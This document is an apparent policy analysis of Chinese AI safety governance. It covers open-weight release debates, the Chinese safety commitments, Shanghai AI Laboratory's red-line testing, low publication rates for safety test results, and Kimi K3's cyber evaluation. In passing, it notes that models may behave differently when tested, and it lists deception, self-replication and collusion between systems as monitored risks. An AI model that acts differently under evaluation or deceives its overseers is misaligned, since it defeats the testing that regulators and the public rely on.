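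The case for openness is strong. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers to look for flaws in its software without sending patients' data abroad, even if its country's experts are not on anyone's list of vetted defenders. Outside researchers can examine open models far more closely than models they can reach only through a chat window. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study them. Open weights also make users less dependent on a few firms that could raise prices or cut off a country. Members of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC (2026), meeting in Chengdu in July, encouraged support for open-source models with strong safeguards.

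The London proposals would take away little of this benefit for most models, because most would fall below the thresholds and a short delay would not matter much. But with a model above a threshold, a hospital without early access has to wait while better-connected hospitals repair their systems, and it may need the help most.

### The American scheme

Six weeks after the London meeting, President Trump ordered US officials to design a voluntary framework with some of the same elements. Under the order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose these partners together, and they resemble the vetted defenders in the London statement. The director of the National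 Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of cyber capabilities. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Officials showed companies the resulting framework in August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covered only closed models, which left out the releases for which the London signatories thought delay especially important. One practical reason was that a voluntary American scheme has little influence over Chinese developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a consultant said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for their open models. But officials were considering extending it to open models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported for Chinese readers that open models might face review if their capabilities jumped.

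The government may see a great deal under this arrangement, but the public can't read the rules. The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) found that smaller and open-source labs feared customers would move to closed models that appeared to have a government's approval.

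### Red lines and industrial policy in the Chinese debate

At the Boao Forum in Hainan in March 2026, Xue Lan also suggested drawing clear red lines for AI applications, according to Ji in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'*. These were different from the red lines on the Beijing list. Other advisers at the forum worried about jobs and data security. Li (2026) reported in *Smart tech seen under spotlight, but the real star is human* that Xue doubted new jobs would appear as they had after earlier technologies, and wanted stronger social security for workers between jobs.

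A government can enforce a red line on applications even when the model has public weights. If it bans employers from letting AI decide whom to dismiss, it can fine a company that does so, whichever model the company downloaded. But a fine will not deter someone planning to poison a water supply, so rules on applications cannot replace checks before release.

Xue does not seem eager for compulsion either. In Washington on 30 April, less than two weeks after the London signatories called for a legal compact, he told Senator Bernie Sanders that China avoids heavy punishment "when nudge may work", and cited Chinese companies' voluntary commitments. He made an exception for clear danger to the public interest, which could well cover the risks in the London statement. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) also records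 his proposal that China and the United States work together on safety standards and emergency protocols.

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, is more suspicious of the field's vocabulary. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have also served as tools of industrial policy. Dong says that American institutions write most of the standards for American products, and that early access follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. Dong gives no example of a safety case keeping a Chinese product out of a market. The complaint about access is stronger, since Anthropic did choose who got Mythos first, and the London signatories never said who would vet the defenders.

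Despite the suspicion, Dong wants more proof of safety, including third-party tests that others can repeat and records kept by AI systems that nobody can alter unnoticed. Cryptography could let a developer prove what happened without revealing its weights. Because models change quickly and may behave differently when tested, Dong wants verification to be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

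Earlier IDAIS statements already contained much of this, in the Beijing plan for international audits and the Venice call for privacy-preserving checks. If China and the United States designed the tests together and recognised each other's results, neither could easily use a safety case as a trade barrier. The London proposal that leading countries build their own testing capacity would help, because China would not have to rely on American testers. But if each country recognised only its own tests, a developer would need two certificates, and each government could still use its certificate to keep foreign models out.

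Joint tests would not settle where to set the thresholds, and Dong concedes that this decision will stay political. The tests would also have to take place before release. Once a model's weights are open, third parties can easily repeat the developer's tests, but attackers can also download the model.

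## What Chinese developers have promised and published since December 2024

A few people from Chinese developers have signed the IDAIS statements, but their signatures did not bind their employers. People from Zhipu AI and ByteDance signed in Beijing, Zhipu was represented again in Venice, and Zhu Yibo of Stepfun signed in Shanghai.

Wei Kai, who signed the Shanghai Consensus, may be a more important link. He works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an industry ministry think tank that leads the work on the Chinese safety commitments. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, he has also been a vice-chair of the new AI safety working group at TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, since March 2026. A technical standard can eventually apply to every developer in the country, including those that never sent anyone to a dialogue.

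### The Chinese safety commitments

Seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in December 2024. According to the summary of the commitments, the signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. CAICT released a revised version in July 2025.

The signatories promise to red-team their models before releasing or updating them. According to CAICT's published text, they give priority to testing large models' general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and their performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep this promise by checking that its model gives sound medical and legal advice, without testing whether it would help someone with a pathogen. The revised version adds a pledge to assess misuse in "frontier fields" and high-risk scenarios, but does not define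 either.

Companies also promise to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and possible risks, which they can do in a service agreement. They do not promise to publish test results or show them to an authority. Each company sets its own risk baselines and chooses "appropriate" safety measures for open-source releases. The text has no rule for what happens when a model fails a test and no equivalent of the Venice demand for a safety case.

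The five companies that joined in July 2025 were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of them is a leading model developer. CAICT also published 43 summaries of how companies were carrying out the commitments, but Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) describes them as fairly generic, with little detail about any one company.

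It is unclear whether DeepSeek supports the revised version. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety*, called the company "conspicuously absent" from the second round. A reader commented under the article that the second round was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek had disclosed in July 2025 how it was implementing the first. Concordia AI also described the five newcomers as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. So DeepSeek has probably not withdrawn from the 2024 commitments, though it may not have endorsed the additions. The promise to red-team would apply to DeepSeek either way, because the first five commitments did not change.

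### Zhipu's promise in Seoul

Zhipu had already made a more demanding promise in May 2024, when it was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks that would set thresholds for severe risks and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. Two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed at the Paris summit in February 2025.

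Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and called compliance elsewhere patchy. Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared in July. Zhipu had promised to publish one, so even a good private document would not fulfil the commitment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that at least 12 companies worldwide had such frameworks by November 2025.

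The index gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- overall and DeepSeek an F. All three failed its section on risk assessment. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also received an F overall. The reviewers used public documents and a survey that Z.ai answered but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, so a company that tests carefully but discloses nothing would score badly. Two of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, have signed IDAIS statements, so the index's support for the scientists' complaints is not wholly independent.

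Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally as they approached red lines. But outsiders could at least see the changes.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's thresholds

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed, and Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese framework, a guide for developers of general-purpose models. It sets early-warning indicators and red lines for several risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, which are all on the Beijing list. The guide also covers manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, and collusion between systems.

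The laboratory then tested 18 Chinese and foreign models against these lines. It used three zones: green for routine deployment, yellow for models that need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red for models whose development or deployment should stop. No model reached the red zone, and none crossed the early-warning line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. For biology and chemistry, the testers could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone.

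If the Shanghai lines had served as the early-warning thresholds in the Venice framework, developers would have had to produce safety cases for many models already in use, but the laboratory had no power to require them. Its tests still brought Chinese practice closer to work abroad, and Elmgren and colleagues noted that it used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

Concordia AI has since begun regularly monitoring 15 leading developers for risks involving cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The reassuring cyberattack results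 of July 2025 are therefore a poor basis for judging the models of late 2026.

### How much developers publish

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, made the broadest count of what the companies themselves disclose. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Stepfun. China Economic Review reported the review in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

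| Models | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, result available by launch | 9 | 1.1% of all models |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result matched to the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Companies rarely publish test results, but these figures don't measure how often they test. Developers may have red-teamed all 813 releases that lacked published results and kept the findings private, which would satisfy the Chinese safety commitments on testing. They might also have shown the findings to officials, as the IDAIS signatories wanted, without outsiders knowing.

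The percentage may also make the leading models look worse than they are. Suppose a company publishes thorough tests of its flagship and then releases ten small variants without separate results. It would score one out of 11, although the flagship is the model most likely to be dangerous. The count starts in 2021, more than three years before the companies made their promises. Even so, nine results by launch is very few for nine companies, and anyone deciding whether to download a model needs the results by then.

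Thirteen Chinese companies signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents in February 2026. In the autumn, Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and efforts to curb cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi. A staged release resembles what the London signatories asked for, if the developer uses the time to test the model and let defenders prepare.

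### Kimi K3 against the IDAIS requests

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day, so it is a fair example of a Chinese frontier model.

Eight days after K3's release, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported the results of an outside test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. This is good evidence that K3 was far behind the American models at the time, but much weaker evidence that it was safe to publish, because a model can trail its rivals and still greatly help a criminal with no hacking skills. The score also doesn't measure K3's abilities in biology.

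The test came after release, when Moonshot could no longer withdraw the model. Outsiders can use the open weights to check some of what the IDAIS signatories wanted, but would need Moonshot or the authorities to tell them the rest.

| Request | What outsiders can learn from the weights | What they would need to be told |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | How K3 performs on the same tests | Which tests Moonshot ran before release |
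| Red-teaming | Which attacks work now | Which attacks Moonshot tried and what it fixed |
| Outside tests | K3's abilities after release | Whether any outsider had earlier access |
| Disclosure to authorities | Nothing | What Moonshot submitted and to whom |
| Data filtering | Whether K3 has dangerous knowledge, and how easily more training adds it | What Moonshot removed from the training data |
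| Monitoring | Nothing about other people's copies | How Moonshot checks requests on its own service |

Developers may have done careful work on the items in the last column without publishing it, or they may have done none. Moonshot can't monitor other people's copies of K3, so it has nothing to disclose about them.

Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that officials in Beijing evidently did not see the open distribution of Moonshot's K3 as an unacceptable risk. They may have studied the company's tests first, or they may never have asked for any.

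### Who would receive the evidence

A Chinese developer that wanted to follow the Venice framework would have trouble finding the right government office. The Cyberspace Administration of China has the most power over AI, but it has focused mainly on content. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that contacts close to the regulators described "safety" as security and control of information. They also found that developers generally treated safety as a matter of complying with rules. Several people told them that American chip restrictions made safety worse by leaving laboratories less computing power for tests. This is plausible, but Chinese companies also have an interest in getting more chips.

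CAICT, a state-affiliated body, already tests models. In July 2025 it assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, with an emphasis on AI coding safety, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) points out that CAICT anonymised most of the results. A hospital choosing a model therefore could not tell which two to avoid. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that most of the coding models CAICT evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

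In February 2026 CAICT extended its benchmark to deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Its planned tests for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and registration is voluntary.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has the technical skill to examine a frontier model, but Graylin and colleagues saw little public evidence that it can legally demand access before release. The lab also develops its own models, so a competitor might hesitate to give it an unreleased one.

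The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It started in February 2025 as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Yao and Xue are among its leaders. An official of China's economic planning agency has confirmed that it has government support. As of October 2025, it had no dedicated staff or budget and did not test models itself. Its main work was representing China abroad.

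### Rules and official statements

Chinese law does not clearly require the missing evidence either. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who works on AI governance, said that regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but adds no new legal requirements.

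Official guidance has moved further than the law. TC260 issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). One of the framework's five principles includes preventing loss of control. TC260 warns in the preface that AI systems have begun to improve themselves, and that the speed and direction of progress might exceed what humans can foresee and control. The framework also makes promoting innovation the first priority. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version as non-binding but a possible preview of future standards and regulations.

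Xi Jinping spoke about the same risk at the World AI Conference on 17 July, the day after Moonshot released K3. He said that as AI advances, countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the English version quoted by MIRI. He also called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In the Chinese text printed by People's Daily, he also encouraged open source, and he did not ask developers to prove anything before a release.

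The conference chair's statement called on the world's leading AI companies to develop AI prudently, fit large models with "necessary guardrails" and ensure the safe deployment of frontier models, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). These requests would still let each company decide for itself whether its guardrails were good enough.

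China may adopt stricter rules for open models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says that Beijing may regulate these models according to risk. China also had new export controls on AI by late October, but Concordia AI did not think they would end open-weight releases.

### Did the dialogues cause any of this?

The best evidence of the Dialogues' influence is in CnAISDA's founding document. The Beijing signatories had wanted governments to be able to stem the "distribution and operation of dangerous models". Eleven months later, CnAISDA called for the means to curb the "proliferation and operation of dangerous models", and for "proliferation" its Chinese text uses the ordinary word for distribution. It also proposed early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, an idea from the Venice dialogue. The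 institutes that Xue and Yao lead hosted CnAISDA's launch, which probably explains the similar wording.

This shows that the scientists brought their ideas into a body with government support, but not that the government adopted those ideas. Singer and colleagues think officials backed CnAISDA mainly because they wanted to take part in global discussions.

The Seoul summit explains the company commitments better than IDAIS does. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found similar and sometimes identical language in the Seoul and Chinese commitments and concluded that Seoul had probably inspired the Chinese ones directly. The Chinese commitments leave out Seoul's focus on red lines, the idea most closely associated with IDAIS. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government trying to revive its economy.

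Companies also signed partly because of domestic precedent. The same industry alliance had helped draft a voluntary pledge before China regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so companies had reason to expect that rules might follow this pledge. Foreign criticism may also have encouraged them to sign, since they wanted customers abroad, but it has not led them to publish much.

The dialogues' influence on Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework is harder to judge. Its red lines and early-warning indicators closely resemble those from the Beijing and Venice dialogues, and some of the laboratory's researchers signed the Shanghai Consensus, as did Concordia AI's chief executive. But Western developers were already using similar thresholds, and the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024, after the Beijing meeting but before Venice. The dialogues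 were probably one of several ways these ideas reached the laboratory.

Any effect of signing on company behavior should be clearest at Zhipu, because its people signed in both Beijing and Venice and the company also made the Seoul pledge. Zhipu scored 0.88 out of 4.3 in the 2026 safety index, and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87. The reviewers found Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers, but it had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul.
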